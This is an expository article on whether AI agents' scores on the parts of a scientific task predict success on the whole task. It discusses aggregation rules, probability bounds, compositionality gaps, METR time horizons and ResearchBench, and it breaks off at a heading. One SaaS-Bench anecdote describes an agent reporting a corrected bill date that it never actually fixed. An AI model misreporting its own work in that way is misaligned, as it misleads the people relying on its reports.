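# Do scores on parts of a scientific task predict success on the whole task?

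## What it means for part scores to add up

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, running code, searching the literature and using other software. Researchers now test agents on substantial scientific tasks, such as reproducing a published paper or running a small study from the first idea to the written report. Agents seldom complete these tasks correctly, so a benchmark that recorded only success or failure would score nearly all of them close to zero. Many benchmark designers therefore split the task into parts, score the agent on each part and report a total.

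A small machine-learning study might require an agent to complete ten steps: search earlier work, state a hypothesis, design an experiment, get the data, clean the data, code a baseline method, code the new method, run both, test whether the difference between them could be chance, and write the report. If the agent gets each step right 70% of the time and the steps fail independently, it will get the whole study right about 3% of the time. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to its own research tasks. If failures on different steps are related, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 70%, depending on how.

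A part score is a score for one component of a larger task. Whole-task success means the agent delivers the required final result and that result is correct as a whole. Benchmarks usually summarise part scores as a partial score, which is the average or weighted sum of the part scores in a task. Some also report a full completion rate, which is the share of tasks on which every required part passes or the score clears a threshold close to 100%. These two measures can differ widely. On 97 multi-stage scientific workflows in *FrontierChallenge* (2026), average scores ranged from 67.5 to 87.9 out of 100, depending on the model and the software around it, while the share of workflows that passed ranged from 3.1% to 20.6%.

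### Where part scores come from

A checklist item, which papers usually call a "rubric item", is one requirement that a grader scores, either yes or no or by degree, after the agent has attempted the whole task. Of all part scores, checklist scores are the closest to the real task, because the agent had to work from its own earlier output and stay within one budget of time and money. But the grader scores only the requirements that somebody thought to list. And when a late item fails, the score doesn't show whether the agent can't do that step or failed only because its output from an earlier step was bad.

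A stage test gives the agent one stage of the workflow with correct inputs, so it shows whether the agent can do that stage under good conditions. It doesn't test whether the agent can keep track of a long history of earlier decisions, divide its budget among stages, or work from files handed over from its own earlier stages, with its own mistakes in them. Leaving these out can raise scores a lot. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) compares stage tests with whole runs for three agent harnesses (the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its work). All three scored higher when they did the stages separately, by an average of 21.3, 16.7 and 12.2 points. The paper attributes this to separate runs removing the errors an agent carries over from its own earlier stages.

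The stand-alone benchmark is furthest from the task. It tests a skill that the task seems to need, such as knowledge of laboratory protocols, with multiple-choice questions or another test separate from any run of the task. Like a stage test, it leaves out the context, the budget and the handovers, and it also relies on a guess that the skill matters for the task.

### Five ways to combine them

Write $p_i$ for the pass rate on part $i$ of a task with $n$ parts.

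| Rule | Formula | Ten parts at 70% | Kind of task it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$ | 70% | Parts have separate and roughly equal value |
| Weighted sum | $\sum_i w_i p_i$, with weights that add to 1 | 70% | Parts have separate but unequal value |
| Product | $\prod_i p_i$ | 2.8% | Every part must pass, and parts fail independently |
| Minimum | $\min_i p_i$ | 70% | Every part must pass, and failures pile up in the same runs |
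| Best of many tries | $1-(1-p)^k$ | over 99.99% (ten tries at one part) | One success in $k$ tries is enough |

The mean and the weighted sum measure how much of the work got done. That is useful for, say, a table of earlier studies in which each correct row saves somebody an hour, but it is a poor way to judge a chain of steps. Weights don't fix this, because designers tend to weight a step by its own importance and ignore how much depends on it.

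*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 106 office tasks in real business software and scores the final state of each with weighted checkpoints. The best model earned 43.9% of the weighted points but completed four of the tasks (3.8%). In one task, the agent had to create a customer record for a company, which was worth 1 of 33 points, but it created a record for the contact person instead. Several later invoices and payments depended on that record, so four more checkpoints worth a total of 9 points also failed, and the agent lost 10 points from one mistake.

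A weighted sum can build such dependence in. *HEPTAPOD* (2025) grades agents on a simulation pipeline in particle physics, and the score for a run is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \prod_{k\le i} S_k,$$

where $S_k$ is 1 if stage $k$ passed and 0 if it failed. A stage earns its weight only when every earlier stage has passed too, so an agent collects nothing for a handsome final plot of the wrong events.

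When a task needs every part to succeed, the usual way to predict success on the whole is the product rule, which multiplies the pass rates of the parts. The rule is exact if the parts pass or fail independently. The product falls quickly as parts are added, and Shi and colleagues point out that twelve checkpoints at 95% each give only a 54% chance of passing them all. The mean doesn't reflect the number of parts, so twenty steps at 70% each still average 70%, even though their product is 0.08%.

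Taking the minimum of the part scores treats the weakest part as the bottleneck. *DISCERN* (2026) tests three stages of scientific work separately and reports both a weakest-stage score (30.6 to 70.1 across the agents, averaged over several tracks) and an overall score from geometric means (39.8 to 78.1). A geometric mean is the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ scores. Uneven scores make it lower than the ordinary average, but the root removes the effect of the number of steps, so ten steps at 70% have a geometric mean of 70%. *DISCERN* warns against reading its totals as end-to-end success rates, and that warning applies to most leaderboards of this type.

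Taking the best of many tries suits tasks where a reliable check can identify a success, such as a formal proof that a computer can verify. If each try has a 5% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. But tries by one model at one problem are rarely independent. A 5% success rate may mean that the model always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others, in which case a hundred tries at each problem still solve only 5% of them.

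*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models five tries at each of 467 tasks on simulated web services. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-mini, passed 68.5% of single tries. If every try had an independent 68.5% chance of success, the model would pass at least once on 99.7% of the tasks and all five times on 15%. It actually passed all five times on 42.2%, and no model passed at least once on more than 92.3%. The tasks differ in difficulty, so a model's successes are concentrated on some tasks and its failures on others.

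### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

Some conclusions follow from part scores without any assumption about how the parts hang together. For a task that needs every part,

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i-(n-1)\Big)\ \le\ \Pr(\text{all parts pass})\ \le\ \min_i p_i .$$

These are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935, though George Boole had the idea in 1854. Engineers also use them, and *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole--Frechet Bounds* (2025) grew partly out of a problem in software reliability. The upper limit holds because all the parts can't pass together more often than the weakest one passes. The lower limit is reached when no two failures occur in the same run. If ten steps each pass 99% of the time, each fails in 1% of runs, so at most 10% of runs contain a failure.

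| Pass rate on each of ten parts | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 3% | 70% |
| 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that both ends of the range can occur for any number of parts. Suppose one agent passes all ten steps in 70% of its runs and fails all ten in the rest, so it finishes 70% of its studies. Another agent fails exactly three steps in every run, with the failures spread evenly across the steps, so it never finishes a study. Both agents score 70% on every step, so their part scores can't be used to tell them apart.

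The lower limit on the whole-task pass rate stays at zero until the mean pass rate of the parts rises above $1-1/n$, which is 90% for ten parts and 99% for a hundred. Part scores alone can therefore guarantee a high pass rate on the whole task only when every part is nearly perfect. For a task that needs just one success, the lower limit is the best single rate, and the upper limit is the sum of the rates, capped at 100%. A hundred tries with a 5% success rate each can therefore give an overall success rate anywhere from 5% to 100%.

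### What breaks the product rule

There is a version of the product that is always right. Write $A_i$ for the event that part $i$ passes. Then

$$\Pr(\text{all pass})=\Pr(A_1)\,\Pr(A_2\mid A_1)\,\Pr(A_3\mid A_1,A_2)\cdots\Pr(A_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1}).$$

Each factor is the chance that a part passes given that all the earlier ones did. The product rule replaces these conditional rates with plain ones. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show with a coin how far off this can be. Let two steps both depend on one fair coin, so that each passes half the time. The product is 1/4. If both steps pass on heads, the true rate is 1/2, and if one passes on heads and the other on tails, it is 0. For two parts in general,

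$$\Pr(A_1,A_2)=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With both parts at 70%, that comes to 49% plus 21 points times $\rho$. Beyond two parts, even a full list of pairwise correlations does not settle the answer.

The most common reason for such a correlation is a shared cause. A clean dataset makes both the coding and the analysis easier, and a gap in a model's knowledge hurts every step that needs that knowledge. Bhardwaj and colleagues had two copies of one small model work in sequence. Both copies failed on 90% of the missions where either did, and the association was weaker when the second model was a different one. When every step in a chain must succeed, this kind of dependence makes the whole chain succeed more often than the product of the steps' success rates predicts, because failures fall on the same runs and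 leave more runs without any. But a second copy of the same model, used to catch the first copy's mistakes, adds less safety than multiplying the failure rates suggests.

Wan and colleagues could check the product rule directly because they tested models on the same kinds of subtask both alone, from a correct starting state, and in chains of up to 20. For chains of two, the average prediction was almost perfect, 84.3% against 84.4%. For chains of 20, leaving out two families of chains that nearly every model failed, the product rule predicted a pass rate of 41.4%, but the models passed 74.4%. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks alone, which predicts 35% for twenty in a row, but it passed 72.7% of the chains. The Fréchet bounds for twenty parts at 94.9% are 0% and 94.9%, so the part scores ruled out very little. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations and don't separate their effects. One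 is that a model that copes with the early part of a chain tends to cope with the rest. The other is that the grader checked only the end of the chain and those earlier results on which something later depended, so a run could pass without redoing every subtask. Part of the 33-point gap therefore comes from how the runs were graded.

Errors that pass from one step to the next also make steps fail together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) collects several measurements of this. In one, with model and task held constant, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual if the previous call was unusual. When errors carry over like this, whether the product of the part scores matches the success rate on the whole task depends on how the parts were scored. Suppose step 1 passes 70% of the time, step 2 passes 70% of the time after a correct step 1, and step 2 always fails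 after a wrong one. The agent completes both in 49% of runs. A checklist inside the run would record 70% for step 1 and 49% for step 2, and their product, 34%, is too low because it counts step 1's failures twice. Testing each step separately with correct inputs would record 70% for both, and their product is exactly 49%, because such a test approximately measures the conditional rate in the chain above.

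Multiplying the stage scores only approximates the success rate on the whole task, because an agent may perform differently on a stage when it is part of a longer task. An agent that writes a sound statistical test on its own may write a worse one after six hours of other work, or may mishandle a correct file that is laid out in an unexpected way. The product of the stage scores is then too high. In Wan and colleagues' 20-subtask chains, again excluding the two hardest families, 77% of the failing runs left the simulated service in the right final state and failed only on the answer they returned. Nearly all of those cases came from two of the simulated worlds, so the pattern may be specific to particular tasks. For questions that combine two facts, researchers measure the compositionality gap, the share of cases in which a model answers each part correctly on its own but fails the combined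 question.

An agent that repairs its errors can succeed more often than the product rule implies, because the rule treats every error as final. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) states this assumption in its mathematical analysis, along with constant and independent accuracy per step, but its experiments include models whose accuracy drifts and which sometimes correct themselves. If our ten-step agent caught and fixed half its failures, each step would end up right 85% of the time and the product would rise from 3% to 20%. With enough repair, whole-task success can exceed even the upper Fréchet bound for first-attempt scores, because the whole task no longer requires every part to pass on the first attempt.

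However, an agent can notice an error and still fail to repair it. One agent in SaaS-Bench saw that it had dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March, planned to correct it, and moved on without checking. At the end it reported the right date, but the bill still had the wrong one. Lin and colleagues discuss a definition that would allow for repair, which counts a step as passed whenever a successful finish is still possible. The chain then holds by construction, but while the agent is working, nobody can observe whether a successful finish is still possible.

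If the list of parts omits a requirement, estimates of success on the whole task can be too high, and statistics on the listed parts can't reveal the error. Suppose an agent passes each of ten steps 99% of the time, but the list omits an eleventh requirement, that the conclusion follows from the results, which the agent meets half the time. The bounds on whole-task success are 90% and 99% with the ten steps alone, but 40% and 50% with the eleventh requirement included. Stage tests are especially prone to this problem because requirements about how stages fit together belong to no single stage. For instance, the workflows in FrontierChallenge require files that agree with one another.

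### Composition and correlation

People often confuse two claims about part scores, composition and correlation, though neither implies the other. Composition means that combining one system's part scores by some rule gives its rate of whole-task success. Correlation means that, within a group of systems, those with higher part scores also tend to do better on the whole task.

Three agents with average part scores of 80%, 85% and 90% might finish 2%, 4% and 6% of their tasks. The correlation is perfect, so the part scores are enough to pick the best agent, but even that agent fails 94% of its tasks. Part scores can also determine success on the whole task even when their mean ranks agents wrongly. Suppose a task has two independent steps, so that the success rates multiply. An agent that scores 90% on one step and 50% on the other completes 45% of tasks, while an agent that scores 68% on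 both completes 46%, although its mean is two points lower.

Wan and colleagues' results show that, in real systems, part scores can correlate with whole-task scores even when the product rule predicts the wrong level. Across their 19 models, pass rates on single subtasks and on chains of 20 correlate at about 0.77, but the product rule misses the pooled level by 33 points. The correlation also depends partly on the choice of models. It drops to about 0.62 without GPT-5.4-mini, which scored far below the others on single subtasks. Almost any two tests of ability, even unrelated ones, will correlate across a panel that runs from weak models to strong ones. The chain results also rest on only eleven simulated worlds, and the uncertainty ranges of all 19 models overlap.

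When models finish almost no tasks, even their ranking by tasks finished means little. In SaaS-Bench, GPT-5.5 earned 43.8% of the weighted points and GPT-5.4 earned 37.0%, but GPT-5.5 finished two of the 106 tasks and GPT-5.4 finished four. That difference could easily be luck, so it is little evidence on whether models with higher partial scores finish more tasks.

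## Two-step questions and long chains of simple steps

A question that combines two facts is about the smallest task that has parts, and researchers can score both the parts and the whole exactly. For example, answering "In what year was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?" requires naming the author, John Boyne, and then giving his year of birth, 1971. A model that knows both facts ought to get the combined question right. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family of language models on two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and found that the models sometimes answered both parts correctly but the combined question incorrectly. They named the rate of these failures the compositionality gap.

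The question about John Boyne comes from *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), which ran the test on newer models with 18 kinds of two-step task. The prompt gave ten examples and then, for instance, a book title, and the model had to reply with the year. On four of the tasks, the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) failed 72% of the combined questions whose steps it could do separately, and the largest (405 billion) failed 39%. This gap narrowed more slowly as the models grew, and was no smaller at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did better. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, though DeepSeek's reasoning model only cut the gap from 41% to 31%.

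Khandelwal and Pavlick also compared the 18 tasks with each other for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3. How often the model could do all the steps of a task did not correlate with how often it also got the combination right ($r^2 = 0.00$). So its scores on the steps did not even help predict which combined tasks it was good at.

A sensible list of parts may also fail to describe how a model does the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded what a model represented at each layer while answering two-step questions. When it had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the opposite usually showed up partway through, but when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, it often reached the right year with no detectable trace of the director. Accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate answer appeared, so its absence doesn't explain the gap.

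### Common sense plus arithmetic

Each question in *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires a choice based on common sense and then one sum. In one example, a garage holds 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers. All the electrical items must go into a weatherproof cabinet, and the model has to work out how many items that is (five). The first sub-question is which items are electrical. The second is how many there are, with the electrical items already identified. These two parts are a sufficient decomposition, because a model that did both perfectly inside the combined question would always get it right.

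On the 180 test questions, 16 models averaged 88% on the common-sense step and 90% on the arithmetic when each was asked alone. They got both steps right on 80% of questions, close to the 79% the product rule predicts, but they answered only 51% of the combined questions correctly. Correlated failures can't explain the gap, because if the models had done each step as well in the combined question as they did alone, they would have scored at least 78%, the lower Fréchet bound. They must have done at least one step worse when the two were combined.

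The models showed this gap even though they were prompted to reason step by step, and it was as large in models trained specifically for reasoning as in the rest. Non-experts didn't show the gap. They got both parts right on 79% of questions and the combined question right on 83%, although different people answered the parts and the whole.

The gap also depends on the kind of steps. On MultiArith, where both steps are arithmetic, it was under one point. On Bamboogle, where both steps are factual, the models got both parts right on 53% of questions and the whole right on 52%. But Alazraki and colleagues measure the gap by subtracting one rate from the other, so questions where a model gets the whole right despite missing a part cancel out questions where it gets both parts right but misses the whole. On Bamboogle, just under a fifth of the failures on combined questions happened when both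 parts were right, which is up to 10% of all the questions, even though the gap was only one point. On AgentCoMa the share was about three-quarters, so the models failed nearly half of the combined questions whose parts they could do, a much higher failure rate than the 29-point gap would imply.

The part scores were still a decent guide to which models were better. Across the 16 models, the share of questions where a model got both parts right correlates at about 0.93 with its combined score. Much of that correlation comes from including weak models. Among the eight models that got both parts right on more than 87% of questions, it is about 0.45. SimpleRL 32B had the best part scores (94%) but came second on the combined questions to Llama 3.3 70B (90%).

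When Alazraki and colleagues padded the common-sense questions with numbers that the step didn't need, accuracy fell only moderately, so longer questions aren't the main problem. They also found that, in two smaller models, the neurons that mattered for the combined question overlapped much more with those for the arithmetic (39% and 54%) than with those for the common-sense choice (3% and 10%). This would fit a model that treats the question as ordinary arithmetic and neglects the choice. But the result covers only two models, and neuron overlap is indirect evidence of why an answer was wrong.

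### Checking that the model really knows the facts

A model may answer one question about a fact correctly without reliably knowing the fact, because it guessed or because the wording suited it. Suppose a combined question needs four dates, and a model gets each date right in 80% of wordings, independently. It will get all four right 41% of the time. If a researcher selects the combined questions for which the model got all four dates right and then asks those questions in new words, the model will again have all four dates right only 41% of the time. The compositionality gap will be 59% even if the model never makes a mistake in combining dates.

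Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, deal with this by counting only the combined questions that pass two checks. They first ask about every fact in several wordings and keep the combined question only if the model's answers are consistently right. They then ask each sub-question alone, using the fact in the same form as the combined question does, and drop the combined question if the model gets any sub-question wrong. The failure rate on the remaining combined questions is the residual composition failure.

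With only the sub-question gate, the measured failure rate was 2.5 to 9.8 points higher, depending on the model. Between 15% and 44% of the questions that passed this gate involved at least one fact that the model didn't reliably know. Correcting for this narrowed the gap, but most of it remained.

The benchmark's 390 questions require a model to compare, rank or select historical events by date, with two to eleven events per question. Three of the models scored between 88% and 90% for stable knowledge of the facts. On the two-event questions that passed both gates, Qwen3-8B failed 0 of 17, Qwen2.5-7B failed 3 of 25 and DeepHermes failed 9 of 19. These samples are small, but the difference between the lowest and highest failure rates is unlikely to be due to chance.

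For Qwen2.5-7B, failure rose from 12% with two events to 70% with about four and 81% with about eight. Some of this rise comes from having to sort the events by date, which neither gate tests and which gets harder as the number of events grows. Testing the facts alone therefore leaves out part of the task. Among four-event questions, Qwen3-8B failed 38% of those that asked which events came after a given one and 93% of those that asked for a full ranking. AgentCoMa is a cleaner test here because its sub-questions also cover the arithmetic.

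The strongest evidence in Yu and colleagues comes from training copies of Qwen2.5-7B in different ways, rewarding right answers to combined questions. When the training included eight-event questions, failure on these fell from 81% to 36%. With the same amount of training but no eight-event questions, it fell only to 72%. Stable knowledge of the facts changed by no more than a point in either case, so the part scores were almost the same for models whose success on the whole task ranged from 19% to 64%.

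Letting a model reason at length also helped a great deal. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B failed between 19% and 29% of the questions with four or more events that passed the gates. Without it, the failure rate had climbed from 57% to 92% as the number of events grew. Yu and colleagues judged that 70 of 251 original failures came from scoring or formatting rather than reasoning. The models all had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence about larger systems. But a model that can do the parts may still need to reason at length before it can do the whole, and short factual tests won't measure that.

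### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

With more steps, there is more time for something to change between the first step and the last. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes an experiment in which the prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. It doesn't have to plan or remember facts from training, so carrying out the steps is almost the only thing that can go wrong.

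Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of those in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. If a model has the same accuracy $p$ on every turn, and a single mistake spoils the run, its chance of a clean run falls to $s$ after

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

turns. At 99% accuracy, it would take 69 turns to fall to 50%. The first-turn score gave far too rosy a forecast because accuracy declined as the run went on. The paper counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong, so the decline isn't just old mistakes showing up again in later scores.

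Accuracy may fall in later turns because the record of the conversation gets longer, because it fills up with the model's own mistakes, or both. To separate these causes, the researchers wrote false histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no mistakes, smaller models still got worse, but models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. Adding mistakes made even these large models less accurate, and adding more lowered their accuracy further, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

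A stage test would miss self-conditioning, because the agent usually sees no record of past mistakes. Correct inputs stop earlier errors from spreading, and they also seem to make some models better at the stage itself. This is another reason the product of stage scores can overestimate success on the whole task.

With reasoning switched on, however, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a completely wrong history as after a clean one. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the task right, whereas an ordinary language model tends to continue the pattern in front of it, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the record. Hiding old turns from ordinary models also helped, but that only works on tasks that don't depend on those turns. Telling models to recheck their totals had mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes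 while checking.

The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in one reply and still get the total right at least 80% of the time. Large models without reasoning managed no more than about six, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If accuracy is constant across the chain, the last two results correspond to 99.95% and 99.99% accuracy per addition. A test of a few hundred single additions would give both models perfect or nearly perfect scores, even though GPT-5 can do a chain five times as long. When the parts are this easy, performance on long tasks has to be tested directly.

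How far this applies to real work is less clear. The researchers found something like self-conditioning in 20%, 33% and 48% of the annotated failures on three agent benchmarks, but it is often a matter of judgement whether an agent repeated a mistake because it had seen itself make it. Real tasks can also have several good plans, and an agent can go back and correct earlier mistakes.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

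Real tasks don't divide into equal, countable steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. It fits a logistic curve to an agent's success at different task lengths and reports the agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length at which the curve passes 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes 80%.

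The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. This is the product rule again, with the parts made very small, and it gives the same answer whether a 60-minute task is cut into six pieces or sixty. Success then halves each time the length grows by the 50% horizon, $T_{50}$:

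$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

Setting $S(t)$ to 80% gives $t=T_{50}\log_2(1/0.8)$, or 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For a 99% success rate, the task has to be about 1/70 as long as the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord reasonably counted as a match given the noise.

Ord's model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. On its original set of tasks, METR put the 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon at 27 minutes, as it stated in the discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure. It also gives Opus 4.5 a 94% chance of success on a 27-minute task, compared with 80% on METR's curve.

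Some of the mismatch may be noise. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and the low end would give a prediction of 35 minutes. The original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised this to 31, which moved the estimate for Opus 4.5 to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that later lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Reducing the original figure by the full 20% would still give a prediction of 74 minutes.

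But older models were off in the same direction. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average slope of the logistic curves as roughly 0.6 for each doubling of task length. That makes the 80% horizon about 0.20 times the 50% horizon, which is well below Ord's 0.32 but above the 0.09 for Opus 4.5.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

Ord had already given a likely reason in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Some tasks are harder than others per minute of human work, and an average over tasks with different failure rates doesn't follow a single exponential curve. The average falls quickly at first, as the agent fails the hard tasks, and then slowly, because the tasks it still completes are mostly easy.

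A simple mixture of easy and hard tasks can reproduce the Opus 4.5 figures. In this mixture, 60% of tasks at every length are easy for the agent, with a half-life of 18 hours, and 40% are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Each task has a constant failure rate, as Ord proposed, but the average success rates look quite different from those of an agent with the same failure rate on every task.

| Human time for the task | One failure rate, half-life 4 h 49 min | Mix of easy and hard tasks |
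|---|---|---|
| 27 min | 94% | 80% |
| 1 h 33 min | 80% | 61% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 24 h | 3% | 24% |

These half-lives are invented, and other mixtures would fit as well. But direct evidence suggests that the kind of task matters. According to a comment in the Opus 4.5 discussion, the model completed about a quarter of the tasks between two and four hours long and about half of those between four and sixteen hours. The shorter group was mostly cybersecurity. A curve that only goes down with length can't fit that pattern, although the groups are tiny. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours.

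The other possibility is that the failure rate really falls as an agent gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, $S(t)=\exp\{-(t/s)^{\kappa}\}$, where $s$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ sets how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant when $\kappa=1$ and falls when $\kappa$ is below 1. Hamilton found $\kappa$ below 1 for every model and an even lower value, 0.37, for humans. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant-rate model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

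The new curve narrows the mismatch for Opus 4.5 but doesn't remove it. At $\kappa=0.6$, which Ord gives as typical of AI agents, the predicted 80% horizon is 44 minutes, and a prediction of 27 minutes would require $\kappa$ near 0.48. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low $\kappa$ for this reason, but Hamilton's estimate was close to those for other agents, and Ord says he is puzzled. Hamilton also found that the Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's logistic one. The two curves nearly agree around 50% success, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about twenty, so neither is much use to someone who needs an agent to be that reliable.

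*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies to Ord and Hamilton that horizon curves can't show whether the failure rate falls within a task. A set of different tasks, each with its own length, gives the same downward-bending curve whether agents become less likely to fail as they go or the tasks differ in difficulty. Demographers have known about this problem since the 1970s. Frail people die earlier and leave a hardier group behind, so the group's death rate rises more slowly than any one person's risk. The paper's solution is to run agents on the same task many times, which holds difficulty fixed.

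The running-total experiment held difficulty fixed, since every addition was about as hard as the last, and the error rate of ordinary models rose as the run got longer. This is a reason to suspect that the falling rate in METR's data comes largely from the mix of tasks, but it's a weak one, because METR's agents can often notice and repair a mistake. The explanation affects how much risk remains halfway through a long study. If agents become more reliable as they go, the second half is less risky than the first. But if tasks merely differ in difficulty, a good first half is a sign that the study was one of the easier ones, and the risk per hour hasn't changed.

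## ResearchBench: finding a hypothesis, split into three parts

In *ResearchBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) split scientific discovery into finding useful earlier ideas, combining them into a hypothesis, and ranking the resulting hypotheses. They call these parts a "near-sufficient" set, meaning that a model that did all three perfectly would nearly always reach the discovery. It isn't obvious that so few steps could be enough. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) first derived the split for chemistry in *MOOSE-Chem*, where they also built a system that runs the parts together.

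### A hypothesis as background plus inspirations

Yang and colleagues assume that most hypotheses in chemistry combine what is already known about a question with a few ideas from elsewhere, which they call inspirations. They also give an example from computing. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, combines multi-layer logistic regression (the background) with the chain rule from calculus (the inspiration). In symbols,

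$$h=f(b,i_1,\dots,i_k),$$

where $h$ is the hypothesis, $b$ is the background and $i_1$ to $i_k$ are the inspirations, usually between one and three in chemistry. The chance of getting from the background to the hypothesis is then

$$P(h\mid b)\approx (r_1c_1)(r_2c_2)\cdots(r_kc_k).$$

Here $r_j$ (retrieval) is the chance of finding inspiration $i_j$ in the literature, given the background and the draft hypothesis so far, and $c_j$ (composition) is the chance of then working that inspiration into the draft correctly. This is the same chain of conditional probabilities as before, with the draft representing all the earlier steps. The formula also assumes that each hypothesis has only one set of inspirations, found in a fixed order, so it ignores other ways of reaching the same hypothesis. The product leaves out ranking, which sorts the finished hypotheses so that scientists know which to test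 first.

*MOOSE-Star* (Yang and Bing, 2026) works through a 2025 paper on spinal cord injury. The research question was how to help microglia, the immune cells of the spinal cord, survive by protecting their lysosomes, the compartments where cells break down waste. For retrieval, a model searched 3,035 papers. It ranked a review of leaking lysosomes twelfth in one round, and in the next it ranked first a study of TFEB, a protein that prompts cells to make new lysosomes. For composition, GPT-5.4 received these two papers in turn. It proposed that leaking lysosomes kill microglia and that TFEB could help the survivors recover. The two proposals scored 9 and 12 out of 12 for their match with the published work. The ranking step would be to pick this hypothesis over others built on the wrong papers, but Yang and Bing didn't study ranking.

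The score of 12 did not reflect an important error. The published paper is mainly about another protein, TREM2, which it found to impede recovery. GPT-5.4 suggested the opposite, that TREM2 may help microglia by activating TFEB. GPT-5.4 lost no points for the error, and the reference summary covers TREM2's role in a separate passage on how the two inspirations fit together. This is only one case, but the model had both inspirations and still got their connection to TREM2 backwards.

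### What ResearchBench measured

Liu and colleagues collected 1,386 papers from 2024 in 12 fields, from leading journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. They chose recent papers so that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. A language model extracted each paper's question, a short survey of earlier work, the inspirations and the hypothesis. It took the inspirations from the paper's references and kept searching until they passed an automatic check that they covered the content of the hypothesis.

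Five doctoral students checked 62 of the papers and found no major problem in 91.9% of them. This gives some support for the split, but the students came from only four of the fields. They could also see the published hypotheses, which made it much easier to tell which earlier ideas were needed.

For the retrieval test, each model received the research question and 75 papers, of which two or three were true inspirations. It cut the list to 15 papers, then to three. The scores for models available in early 2025 are the share of true inspirations that remained after each cut.

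| Model | Among the 15 kept | Among the 3 kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.4% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.4% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.2% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.7% | 11.9% |
| Random choice | 20% | 4% |

These are impressive results for finding connections that were new in 2024. But the scores in the middle column are less useful for predicting success on the whole task, because at least 12 of the 15 papers passed to the next step are not the true inspirations. Many of these are also hard to rule out. GPT-4o kept 55% of the wrong papers that were closest to the source paper, compared with 2% of those from unrelated fields.

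The scores also count each inspiration separately, while a hypothesis may need two or three. If GPT-4o has an independent 45.7% chance of finding each one, it finds both of two 21% of the time and all of three 10% of the time. But some of the "wrong" papers may contain the same idea as the right one, in which case the scores understate how well retrieval works.

Liu and colleagues tested composition by giving the models the true inspirations, and ranking by asking the models to choose the better of two hypotheses. They judged the models good at both. But the composition test covers that stage alone, so it can't show what a model would do with a list of mostly wrong inspirations.

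### Where discovery begins and ends

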